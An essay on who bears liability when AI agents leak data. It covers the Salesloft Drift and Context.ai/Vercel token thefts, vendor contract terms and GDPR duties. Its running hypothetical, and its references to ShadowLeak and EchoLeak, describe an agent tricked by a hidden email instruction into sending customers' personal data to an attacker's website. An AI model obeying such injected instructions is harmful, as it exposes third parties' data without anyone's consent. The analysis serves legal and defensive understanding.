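Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Its product Drift includes an AI chat agent. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* mentions dozens of agents for jobs such as researching companies and identifying buyers. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records.

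The attacker broke into Salesloft months before taking customers' Salesforce data. According to Salesloft's statement in SecurityWeek, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account, where its developers kept their code, between March and June 2025, and downloaded material, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host, and stole the tokens for customers' connected services.

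When Salesloft published these findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into either GitHub or AWS. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security company SpecterOps, partly explains the AWS access. Salesloft kept deployment secrets, the credentials for installing its software on its servers, in GitHub, so an intruder there could reach AWS as well. SpecterOps adds that customers who turned on Drift had made their own security depend on Salesloft's cloud, though most probably thought of Drift as another approved Salesforce app. They could not inspect that cloud and had to rely on Salesloft's word or an auditor's assurance report.

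The thefts from Salesforce began no later than 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, reproduces some of the attacker's queries. The attacker first counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The attacker also requested the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently and, in a separate query, up to 10,000 support cases.

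Google thinks the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People often paste passwords and settings into support cases when asking for help. The harm therefore varied a lot between victims. Dynatrace, a software company, reported losing only business contact details, but McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* says that some companies' stolen support records contained passwords and other secrets. The attacker could use those secrets to get into other companies that had never used Drift.

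Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), though the number that lost data could be lower.

### Who told the victims

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified affected organisations. Larsen and colleagues do not say who first noticed the thefts.

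Salesloft's first warning was too narrow because it indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that on 9 August the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Because Google ran the mail service, it could identify the affected users, cancel the Drift Email tokens and tell the administrators, even though it was not a Drift customer and nobody had broken into its systems.

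The affected companies then had to warn their own customers. Fastly, which helps websites load quickly, began notifying customers on 4 September and advised them to replace any credentials they had shared in support cases, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a collection of victims' statements. That was almost four weeks after the first known thefts. A Fastly customer whose password was in one of those cases could have had an intruder in its systems for most of August without any reason to suspect Drift.

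The chain was even longer at AppFolio, which makes software for property managers. AppFolio learned of the incident on 22 August, according to its breach notice, which is quoted in *AppFolio Data Breach Investigation* (2025), a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Strauss Borrelli. The people affected had dealt with AppFolio's customers. For example, a tenant might have given her details to a landlord who used AppFolio, which used Salesloft. She would have had no contract with either software company.

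In October a hacking group called ShinyHunters threatened to publish Salesforce customers' data from the incident unless Salesforce paid. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that Salesforce told its customers it would not pay.

Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, since the attacker had come in through GitHub. This may matter to a customer deciding whether to turn Drift back on, but it does little to reduce Salesloft's responsibility, because Salesloft controlled the GitHub account and the AWS environment as well as Drift.

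### What each company could see

Customers could not have seen the tokens being copied, because that happened on Salesloft's side. But to use a token, the attacker had to request data from Salesforce, which sent it directly to the attacker. Salesforce's logs could therefore record the query and the IP address it came from. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that this did not affect the logs.

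The queries ran under Drift's own authorised connection, so a customer glancing at the log might have seen nothing odd. Google published the attacker's internet addresses and the names the attacker's software gave when it connected, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Most of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The addresses would not identify the thief, but a customer could search the log for them to find out when someone had used Drift's access and which queries they had run.

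Customers could not get some of this evidence directly. Google advised victims to open a Salesforce support case to obtain the attacker's specific queries. Fastly analysed its audit logs and also worked with Salesforce to confirm that it had contained the incident.

Attackers using the Drift tokens read and took the data in a single event, which a company other than the breached vendor logged. ShadowLeak would have left a customer much less evidence, because the data was sent from OpenAI's servers in a separate request from the one that read it.

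Even so, Salesforce's logs covered only part of what a victim needed to know. If the attackers found a database password in a support case and used it, the evidence would be in the database's log. Salesforce would also have no record if they copied conversations that Drift itself had stored. To learn about that copying, customers depended on Salesloft, just as ShadowLeak's potential victims depended on OpenAI, and CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained what the attackers did in its environment.

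### Context.ai and one employee's "Allow All"

Context.ai launched an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. The product was for individual consumers who signed up themselves. At least one person signed up with a work account from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

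Trend Micro traces the theft to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product.

Shutting down a server does not cancel a token that someone has already copied. On 19 April, at least 19 days after discovering the intrusion, Context.ai said that the intruder had probably taken tokens belonging to some of its consumer users and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai had learned this partly from Vercel.

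Google's advice to Drift customers suggests that Context.ai could have assumed in March that every token in the environment had been stolen and warned all its users. Whether this would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker got into Vercel's systems, and neither company's statement gives that date.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Customers store "environment variables" in those systems. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

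What an attacker could reach with a stolen token depended heavily on its permissions. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to the mail accounts that users had connected to Drift, and Google said the attacker could not have used them to reach other accounts in the same organisation. At Vercel, one employee's token led, through further steps, to other companies' secrets.

Vercel found its affected customers through its own records. It first contacted a limited group, then searched its logs more widely for suspicious requests and reads of environment variables. The wider search found a small number of additional victims, as well as a few accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started at Vercel. A customer that discovers someone else using its database password may have trouble telling whether the password leaked from Vercel, since any company that held it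 could have been the source.

Vercel advised customers to check their activity logs and replace any exposed secrets, and warned that deleting a project was not enough because the stolen keys might still work elsewhere. Vercel said Context.ai's tool had hundreds of users across many organisations, and it published the app's identifier so other organisations could check whether their employees had connected it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

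The two companies describe the fault differently. Context.ai stresses that Vercel was not its customer, that the employee chose "Allow All", and that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Vercel's bulletin begins with the compromise of Context.ai and does not mention the permissions or the settings. Context.ai has a point, because an employer can limit which outside apps its staff connect, and doing so was probably Vercel's best chance to prevent the theft. But Context.ai offered the broad access, stored the resulting token, and lost that token to the attacker.

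Vercel's customers had no part in any of those decisions. They could have marked more of their variables as sensitive, but Vercel has since promised "stronger defaults", which suggests it did not want to leave this to them. Their contracts were with Vercel, and many had probably never heard of Context.ai. A customer seeking compensation could claim against Vercel under the contract, subject to any liability cap. A claim against Context.ai would need a basis other than contract, such as negligence.

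### The lawsuits over Salesforce data

The victims of the Drift thefts included many people in that position. In October 2025, plaintiffs sued both AppFolio, which had chosen Drift, and Salesloft, which had lost the tokens, in a federal court in Georgia (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). They alleged that the breach had exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had done business with AppFolio's customers. The suit was a proposed class action when filed, meaning that the court had yet to decide whether the plaintiffs could represent everyone affected.

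Salesforce faces many more suits. Plaintiffs had filed at least 14 in Northern California by September 2025, some of them also against Salesforce customers such as the insurer Allianz Life, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). They argue that Salesforce should have secured its platform better. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 1.1 Million or More* (2025) reports that one plaintiff, Malcolm Scott, calls the theft of data on 1.1 million customers of the insurer Farmers a "hub-and-spoke" breach with Salesforce as the hub. That theft took place in May 2025, before anyone used the Drift tokens.

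The hub theory did badly at its first test, in December 2025, when the panel of judges that groups similar federal cases refused some plaintiffs' request to bring 41 suits over stolen Salesforce data before one court. The U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) describes separate attacks in which criminals deceived the staff of individual Salesforce customers, "not an exploit of Salesforce itself". The facts would differ for each company, such as which employee was involved and whether the company had procedures to guard against such deception. The panel did send the suits over a breach at the credit bureau TransUnion, including several that also name Salesforce, to a single judge in Chicago.

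The panel was deciding how to organise the cases, not who was liable, but it noted that most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. Most of the plaintiffs had sued the company they gave their data to.

The panel's reasoning would fit the Drift thefts less well. The attacker broke into one vendor and stole tokens for many customers, so every victim would have the same questions about Salesloft's GitHub account and AWS environment, and Salesloft would have most of the answers. Salesforce would be in a stronger position than Salesloft, since Google concluded that the thefts did not come from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform.

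In January 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley combined 13 of the Northern California class actions into one case, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). On 22 May, Salesforce asked her to dismiss the case. The docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the hearing for 29 October 2026.

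Two older cases suggest that people who have no contract with a vendor can get a claim against it past a motion to dismiss. Consumers sued Accellion, which sold file-transfer software to organisations, after a breach exposed their data. In October 2024 a judge in Northern California let their negligence claim proceed because they had plausibly alleged that Accellion owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024). A year later a court in Montana allowed negligence and consumer protection claims by Los Angeles parents and students against Snowflake. Their school district was one of at least 165 organisations that had lost data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

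Neither ruling found the vendor liable, and a claim that survives may still be worth little. In the Accellion case, the judge later let the plaintiffs sue as a class only for nominal damages, a small sum that recognises a wrong but doesn't compensate for a measured loss. The plaintiffs tried to widen that order with a new damages expert, but the judge refused, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*.

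## What vendors' standard contracts assign to the customer

The customer has a contract with the agent's vendor, unlike most of the people whose data leaks. A customer too small to negotiate has usually accepted the vendor's standard terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for what happens under its account, and in most cases limit what it can recover from the vendor to one year's fees.

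### The terms side by side

An OpenAI business customer agrees to several documents. The main one is the services agreement, which covers confidentiality, indemnities and liability. The current version is dated 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025), which covers personal data, took effect the same day. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set rules for particular features, including agents, and override the services agreement if the two conflict.

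Anthropic's documents have a similar structure but a different order of priority. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) prevails over the main contract, the *Commercial Terms of Service*. The June 2025 version of those terms was still in force on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Version dates | Services agreement: May 2025 text, since replaced by the version of 1 January 2026. Data processing addendum: 1 January 2026. Service terms: 13 November 2026 | Commercial terms: 17 June 2025. Data processing addendum: 24 February 2025 |
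| Agent's actions | Customer is responsible for what agents do and share on its behalf, and for overseeing them | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account |
| Vendor's security duty | Reasonable and appropriate measures | Reasonable and appropriate measures. Customer agrees in advance that the listed measures are appropriate |
| Breach notice | Without undue delay after OpenAI becomes aware. Personal data only | Within 48 hours after Anthropic becomes aware. Personal data only |
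| Customer's audit right | At most once a year, at the customer's expense | Normally at most once a year, at the customer's expense |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, fees the customer owes | Indemnities |

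OpenAI's exceptions have the same wording in the January 2026 version, which ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes.

Microsoft spreads its terms over more documents and changes them often. Microsoft (2026) issued the current edition of its data protection addendum in November. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions between May and November to its terms on the responsible use of AI services, and describes most of them as clarifications. Microsoft's customer agreement makes a customer responsible for any use of the products that breaks the agreement. This clause is narrower than OpenAI's clause on agents. An employee who set off an attack like EchoLeak by asking Copilot an ordinary question would not have broken the agreement.

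### The shared-responsibility model and a hidden instruction

Dividing security tasks between vendor and customer is an idea from cloud computing, where it is called the shared-responsibility model. In AWS's version, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and basic software, and customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning their data, accounts and settings. If a customer leaves a storage folder open to the public, for example, that is the customer's failure. The division depends on the service. Customers who rent a bare server have to update its operating system themselves, while AWS does this for a managed database.

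OpenAI divides responsibility for agents in a similar way. It agrees to secure its own services, and its terms for app developers require a company that builds a custom connector to secure its own end of the link. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent. Under the data processing addendum, the customer is also responsible for "certain configurations and design decisions", such as how long to keep data, but this does not reduce OpenAI's own security duty.

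This division does not clearly assign responsibility for a leak caused by a hidden instruction. Suppose OpenAI is the vendor in the earlier example, where an email made the furniture shop's agent send 400 shoppers' names and addresses to a stranger's website. The shop connected the mailbox and could have filtered out the hidden text. OpenAI built the agent that followed the instruction, and its server sent the request. Nobody broke into OpenAI's systems, and the shop did not leave anything open to the public.

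OpenAI could point to its rules on agents, which make customers responsible for actions agents take "on your behalf" and require customers to set limits and review what their agents do. But the shop cannot review a web request that its logs don't show. Since the rules call for oversight "appropriate to the task", the shop could argue that it had reviewed everything OpenAI let it see.

The shop could also argue that the agent acted on the stranger's instructions, not the shop's. In the addendum, OpenAI promises to process personal data only on the customer's instructions, which it defines as the contract documents and any instructions given through the service's tools, and a stranger's email is neither. The customer authorises OpenAI to send data to the services behind any connectors the customer turns on, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data once another company's service has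 received it. However, the stranger's website was not behind any connector the shop had turned on.

Two other clauses might help the shop. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to disclose a customer's content to third parties without permission, and its server sent the addresses to a third party. OpenAI also warrants that the service will work largely as its documentation describes, including any documentation it has made public. It has published a post about safety that describes how its agents check URLs before opening them. If the agent had skipped that check, the shop could claim a breach of warranty, though OpenAI might reply that a safety post isn't product documentation.

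OpenAI's best argument is that its rules on agents prevail over the main agreement, but those rules do not expressly release it from its other promises, so the shop would have a reasonable case. An Anthropic customer might have a better one on this point, because Anthropic also promises, in the document that prevails, to follow the customer's instructions. But in the same document, the customer agrees that Anthropic's listed security measures are appropriate. They include encryption, passwords of at least 16 characters and "appropriate network traffic filtering". The customer would probably have to argue that appropriate filtering includes filtering the addresses an agent opens.

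An arbitrator would probably decide such a dispute, because both vendors send most disputes to arbitration and bar class actions. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement groups similar claims, though, if at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file them within 90 days of each other. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may learn little from one customer's win about how the clauses work.

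### Which contract covers which part of the agent

During a single task, an agent can send data outside the contract that the customer thinks applies. In August 2026, for example, Microsoft added Web IQ, a service that lets AI agents search the web, to the list of services that its data protection addendum does not cover. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, describes an agent that puts a customer's name or a disputed contract term into a web search to get better results. The agent may run under the usual addendum in the region the organisation chose, but the search leaves that region, and Microsoft does not state in its public terms where it goes. Microsoft and the organisation are separate controllers of any personal data in the search.

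Under the same update, businesses that pay Microsoft's consultants to build an agent now receive it "as is" and are responsible for testing it and running it safely, unless they have a separate services agreement. SAMexpert notes that this disclaimer used to cover only work that Microsoft supplied free of charge.

Customers also have less time to object when a vendor brings in another company to process their data. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut its notice of new AI sub-processors from six months to 30 days in May 2026. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, and Anthropic gives them 15. Both accept liability for their sub-processors' mistakes, up to the same cap that applies to their own mistakes.

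### When the vendor has to tell the customer

If a hidden instruction in an email tricks an agent into leaking personal data, the customer may have a stronger claim to be notified under OpenAI's contract than under Anthropic's. Anthropic defines a security breach as a breach "of Anthropic's security", so it could argue that tricking the agent was not one. OpenAI's definition covers any breach of security that exposes personal data OpenAI processes. When notice is required, Anthropic must give it within 48 hours and OpenAI "without undue delay".

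Microsoft promises to notify affected customers within 72 hours of officially declaring a security incident, and the promise covers customer data in general. If its engineers noticed strange traffic on a Monday and declared an incident on Thursday, the customer might hear nothing until Sunday. Microsoft's guidance on breach notices also allows for cases where notifying customers would put others at greater risk.

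These deadlines start when the vendor becomes aware of a breach, not when the leak happens. OpenAI learned of the ShadowLeak flaw in June 2025, but knowing about a flaw is different from knowing that someone has used it. A vendor that never searches its records may never become aware of a breach, and so may never have to report one. Once Anthropic is aware, it must investigate and, where reasonably possible, estimate how many people and records the breach affected. OpenAI promises "reasonable assistance" with the customer's legal duties.

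A customer that suspects a leak could ask for an audit. OpenAI allows one only as far as data protection law requires, and where the law permits, it can offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead. Such a summary is unlikely to show where a particular customer's agent sent data at a particular time. Anthropic is more flexible. It allows a second audit within a year if there are signs that it has not complied with the addendum, and it covers its own costs when the audit follows a security breach. But the customer may use the results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic has complied. Anthropic might object if the customer used them to claim damages.

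### How much the customer can recover

An indemnity would protect the customer best, because the vendor would have to cover claims that other people brought against the customer. Both vendors offer one for intellectual property claims. The vendor may have to pay if a photographer sues the shop because an AI-generated advert copies her picture, but it has no such duty if 400 shoppers sue because the agent leaked their addresses.

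The customer may even have to pay the vendor under an indemnity of its own. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to "Customer Content", meaning what the customer put into the service and what came out. If the shoppers sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to make the shop pay, and the liability cap would not limit the amount. Anthropic's customers make a similar promise about the data they provide, but it does not apply to the extent that Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of the law caused the claim. OpenAI's text has no matching exception, although an arbitrator might read one into it.

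Without an indemnity, the customer has to prove that the vendor broke the contract and that this caused its loss. The cap matters only if it succeeds. The table shows a hypothetical customer that pays $240,000 a year and suffers a leak costing $2 million. The example assumes that the customer wins and that all of its costs qualify as damages.

| Hypothetical case | Most the customer can recover | Share of the loss | Left with the customer |
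|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | $240,000 | 12% | $1,760,000 |
| Cap of five years' fees | $1,200,000 | 60% | $800,000 |
| Cap of fees paid in the past year, leak after three months of monthly billing | $60,000 | 3% | $1,940,000 |
| Cap of $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.05% | $1,999,000 |

A new customer can end up with much less than 12 per cent because both vendors base their liability caps on the fees it has already paid, not the annual price. The last row shows Anthropic's cap for services still in testing, which its *Service Specific Terms* set at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for such services and warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its finished products. Before connecting a mailbox to a new agent, a customer should therefore check whether the vendor labels it a beta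 or a preview.

The amount a customer can recover also depends on the type of loss. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million loss is profit the customer lost when its own clients left. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, so only $500,000 would count. Under a cap of one year's fees, the customer would still recover $240,000. Under a negotiated cap of five years' fees, it would recover $500,000, or 25 per cent of its loss, instead of the 60 per cent it would recover if lost profits counted. A customer that asks for a higher cap should therefore also ask Anthropic to accept liability for indirect losses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already allows claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaches its security measures or its duty of confidentiality, but the cap still applies to those claims.

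A customer can avoid OpenAI's liability cap mainly by proving gross negligence. To do that, it would want to know when OpenAI learned of the weakness, what its engineers recommended and how long it waited to act. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. The arbitrator would also have to decide how a careful vendor defends against prompt injection. Hengesbaugh points out that AI legislation could set a standard of care, which would give companies that met it a defence.

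Customers with bargaining power can change the terms. OpenAI's order form, the document that records a particular purchase, prevails over its standard agreement, so the parties can set a higher liability cap in it. Anthropic accepts changes made in a signed document.

### The case for making vendors pay more

secureagentics, a newsletter on AI security, objects that vendors sell agents with a weakness they know they may never fix, and then disclaim liability for it. It advises customers to assume that the vendor will not cover them. This goes slightly too far, since a customer that proves a breach of contract can recover up to the cap. For a loss many times the annual fee, though, the advice is close to the truth.

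The economic version of the objection draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution. For a service-side leak, the vendor will often be that party. It can protect every customer by building one check on outgoing web addresses, whereas each customer would have to buy its own mail filter, which might miss the malicious email anyway. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without its customers installing anything.

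A low cap gives the vendor less reason to prevent leaks. Suppose a vendor could prevent the $2 million leak by spending $500,000. That would be worthwhile if it had to pay for the whole loss, but with a cap of $240,000, this customer's claim alone would not justify the expense. Other customers' claims might, if the same flaw affected them, and the vendor also has its reputation to protect. But a customer that never learns of a leak will neither claim nor complain, so both incentives are weakest for leaks that customers cannot see.

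In reply, vendors point to the customer's choices. OpenAI's terms emphasize that the customer decides what access and authority an agent gets, and its addendum leaves the type of personal data to the customer's "sole discretion". Two customers might pay the same fee while one connects a mailbox full of newsletters and the other connects its merger plans. The vendor can't easily tell them apart, and only the second customer knows how much harm a leak would do. A customer can also prevent some leaks easily, for instance by requiring approval before an agent sends email.

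Vendors can also argue that unlimited liability would raise prices or make the service impossible to offer. Anthropic hints at this in its terms, which call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain". The argument is weak for rare, isolated leaks. If one customer in 1,000 had a $2 million leak each year, covering every loss would cost an average of $2,000 per customer, less than 1 per cent of a $240,000 annual fee. The argument is much stronger for a flaw that affects many customers at once. A thousand leaks of that size would cost $2 billion, while those thousand customers pay $240 million a year. Even a cap of five years' fees would expose the vendor to $1.2 billion in claims.

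The risk of a mass leak justifies having some cap, but it does not justify using the same cap however the data got out. A contract could set a higher cap for data that left in a request the vendor could have blocked, and keep the ordinary cap for leaks through permissions the customer chose to grant. To apply these caps, the parties would need a record of how the data left. Regulation may also shift the burden. secureagentics quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that leaving governance to end users "is unlikely to be workable in all cases".

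### Personal data and trade secrets

When personal data leaks, the law may require the vendor to tell the customer even if the contract does not. US state breach laws generally require a company that holds personal data for another business to notify that business, which must then notify the people affected. California's law requires the holder to notify the business immediately after discovering the breach. If OpenAI's servers leaked the shop's records, OpenAI would have to tell the shop, and the shop would have to tell its shoppers.

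These laws usually cover only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank details. A list of 400 names and postal addresses might not qualify. The notice terms in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts cover personal data more generally, so the shop could be entitled to a notice that state law did not require. The GDPR also covers names and addresses, and requires a contract between controller and processor.

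Breach-notice laws and contract terms protect trade secrets much less than personal data. If the agent leaks the design of an unreleased chair, or the prices the shop pays its suppliers, breach laws written for personal data generally do not apply, so the shop has to rely mainly on its contract. The breach-notice terms in OpenAI's and Anthropic's addenda also cover only personal data. Anthropic promises to secure all the data a customer submits, but to report breaches only of the personal data. If one stolen email contained both a shopper's address and the chair design, the shop might learn of the design leak only because of the address. Microsoft's 72-hour breach-notice promise covers customer data of any kind.

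OpenAI and Anthropic both treat customers' content as confidential, so the shop could claim for breach of confidentiality if it found out about the leak. But neither confidentiality clause requires the vendor to report a leak, and the liability cap applies to any damages. OpenAI's agreement also lets the shop seek a court order against further disclosure, but that would be little use once a competitor had the design. A customer with valuable secrets would do better to negotiate a clause, before it connects the agent, that requires the vendor to report any leak of its content by a set deadline.

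If the shop could identify whoever took the design, it could sue them under trade secret law. It would normally have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the design secret. The thief might argue that the shop was careless to give a hosted agent access to the design, and the shop would then need its contract with the vendor as evidence against that claim.

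## How the GDPR divides duties between customer and vendor

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and standard terms usually favour the company that wrote them. The GDPR adds duties that customer and vendor cannot waive by contract, and some of these apply directly to the vendor. This section assumes that the furniture shop in the earlier example is in the EU. A hidden instruction in an email made the shop's hosted agent send 400 shoppers' names and addresses to a stranger's website. The request came from the vendor's server, so the shop's logs don't show it.

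### Controller and processor

Under Article 4, the shop is the controller because it determines the purposes and means of the processing. It is still the controller even though it never sees the vendor's servers. A company can be a controller without having access to the data, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines are available on dataprotection.ro.

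Article 24 requires a controller to take appropriate measures to comply with the GDPR and to be able to show that it complies. In its February 2026 guidance, the AEPD applies this to agents by treating them as a means of processing like any other, so the company that chose to use an agent remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. The shop must also reassess its risks when it adds an agent, because the processing has changed.

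When another company supplies the whole agent as a service, the AEPD normally treats the supplier as a processor. For the other services an agent contacts, it asks what the relationship would be if no agent were involved. A service that receives personal data to do part of the customer's job is a processor. An insurer that receives a claim from a clinic's agent is a separate controller, just as it would be if a clerk had sent the claim. A service that only supplies opening hours, and can't link the request to anyone, has no role under the GDPR.

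This comparison works well for services that the customer chose in advance. It works less well when an agent chooses a service during a task, because a clerk usually picks from suppliers that the company has approved, while the agent may pick one that nobody at the company has assessed. The AEPD warns that an agent could even give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf.

The UK kept the same roles in its own version of the GDPR. In January 2026 the ICO said, as the AEPD had, that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". It was less confident about how to divide that responsibility, and listed deciding who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain among the new risks of agents. The trade association techUK says this is harder when several companies supply different parts of one system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026)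 advises companies to settle the roles at every layer and write the duties into their contracts. The ICO's report is not formal guidance, as the law blog Inside Privacy points out, so neither customer nor vendor can rely on it as a rule in a dispute.

Inside Privacy also asks whether laws written for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that act with significant independence. They mostly can for a simple hosted agent with one vendor and one customer. An agent is not a legal person, so the law has to attribute its actions to a company, and the existing roles provide a way to do that. These roles fit less well when the agent starts using other services as it works, because the companies can't agree in advance on the role of a service that neither knew the agent would use.

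Article 26 covers companies that decide the purposes and means of processing together. If the shop and the vendor used shoppers' emails in a joint project to improve the agent, they would probably be joint controllers. They would have to agree who does what, and a shopper could exercise her rights against either. An ordinary subscription doesn't normally make them joint controllers, since the vendor has no say in why the shop keeps its shoppers' addresses.

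### When the vendor becomes a controller

Thomas Helbing's *Controllers and Processors*, a lawyer's explainer, notes that a company is a controller to the extent that it helps decide the purposes or essential means of the processing, even if the contract calls it a processor. This rule is in Article 28(10), which the UK's version of the law keeps in its *Chapter IV Controller and processor*. It applies only "in respect of that processing", so one company can be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another.

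Suppose the shop has the agent read shoppers' emails to trace deliveries, and the vendor copies those emails to train its next model without the shop's permission. Training is the vendor's own purpose, so the vendor becomes the controller of the training copy. If that copy leaks, the vendor itself has to notify the regulator and answer to the shoppers as a controller. It remains the shop's processor for tracing deliveries.

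A vendor may also lawfully use some data for its own purposes. The AEPD says further uses such as retraining and security could be legitimate, though it expects the customer to keep control of them. Microsoft's terms make Microsoft a separate controller of personal data in certain web searches by agents. A vendor in that position has a controller's duties even though it has broken no rule.

It is harder to say whether an agent's unforeseen act can make the vendor a controller. The shop could argue that only a controller may decide the essential means of processing, which include who receives personal data. On this argument, the vendor made a controller's decision because it built and ran the agent that picked the recipient.

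I think this argument fails for most leaks. The vendor did not choose the stranger's website or want the stranger to have the addresses. An attacker got past its safeguards, which is a failure of security. If such a failure were enough to make the vendor a controller, any processor that an attacker tricked would become one. The argument is stronger if the vendor knows its agent regularly sends data to recipients customers haven't approved, and keeps this behaviour because it makes the product more useful. The vendor would then have made a decision about recipients.

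The shop seldom needs to win this point, though. A processor may process data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 82 makes the processor liable for damage if it acts outside them. In case C-683/21, decided in 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for its processor's actions, with exceptions. One exception is for processing to which the controller cannot reasonably be taken to have agreed. The shop could argue that this exception covers sending its shoppers' addresses to a thief, but it would still have to defend its choice of vendor and settings.

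### Choosing the vendor and keeping track of the chain

Under Article 28, a customer (the controller) may use only vendors (processors) that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The contract must require the vendor to follow documented instructions, secure the data and help the customer with breach notifications. The vendor must also give the customer all the information needed to show compliance with Article 28, and allow audits and inspections by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints.

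The audit right in Article 28 is the legal minimum behind OpenAI's terms, which allow an audit only as far as data protection law requires. The shop could argue that this right entitles it to any record of the request that leaked the addresses, since that record would show whether the vendor had followed instructions. The vendor could reply that Article 28 covers evidence about its controls, and that raw logs might expose other customers' data. The shop's argument is stronger, because the article covers "all information necessary" and the vendor could remove other customers' data first. But Article 28 doesn't specify what the vendor has to log, so the audit right is of little use if the vendor never recorded the request.

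Depending on how seriously an agent could affect people, the AEPD says the customer should collect evidence of compliance beyond the formal requirements, for instance by running tests and studying incidents that other controllers have reported. A clinic that connects an agent to patient records would therefore need to do more than sign the data processing agreement. It could put a harmless hidden instruction in a test mailbox and check whether the agent follows it.

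A test like this reveals less about an agent than about ordinary software. The AEPD notes that the same input can lead an agent to take very different actions over time, which makes audits and other advance checks less reliable. The clinic's agent might ignore the planted instruction in March and follow a similar one in June, after the vendor has changed the model.

The customer's duties also extend to companies with which it has no contract. In October 2024, at the Danish regulator's request, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, which covers chains of processors. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* explains that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, together with a description of the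 processing. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the vendor has to supply these details for the whole chain. The customer always has to check that every company in the chain can meet the GDPR's requirements, but it can check less thoroughly when the risk is low.

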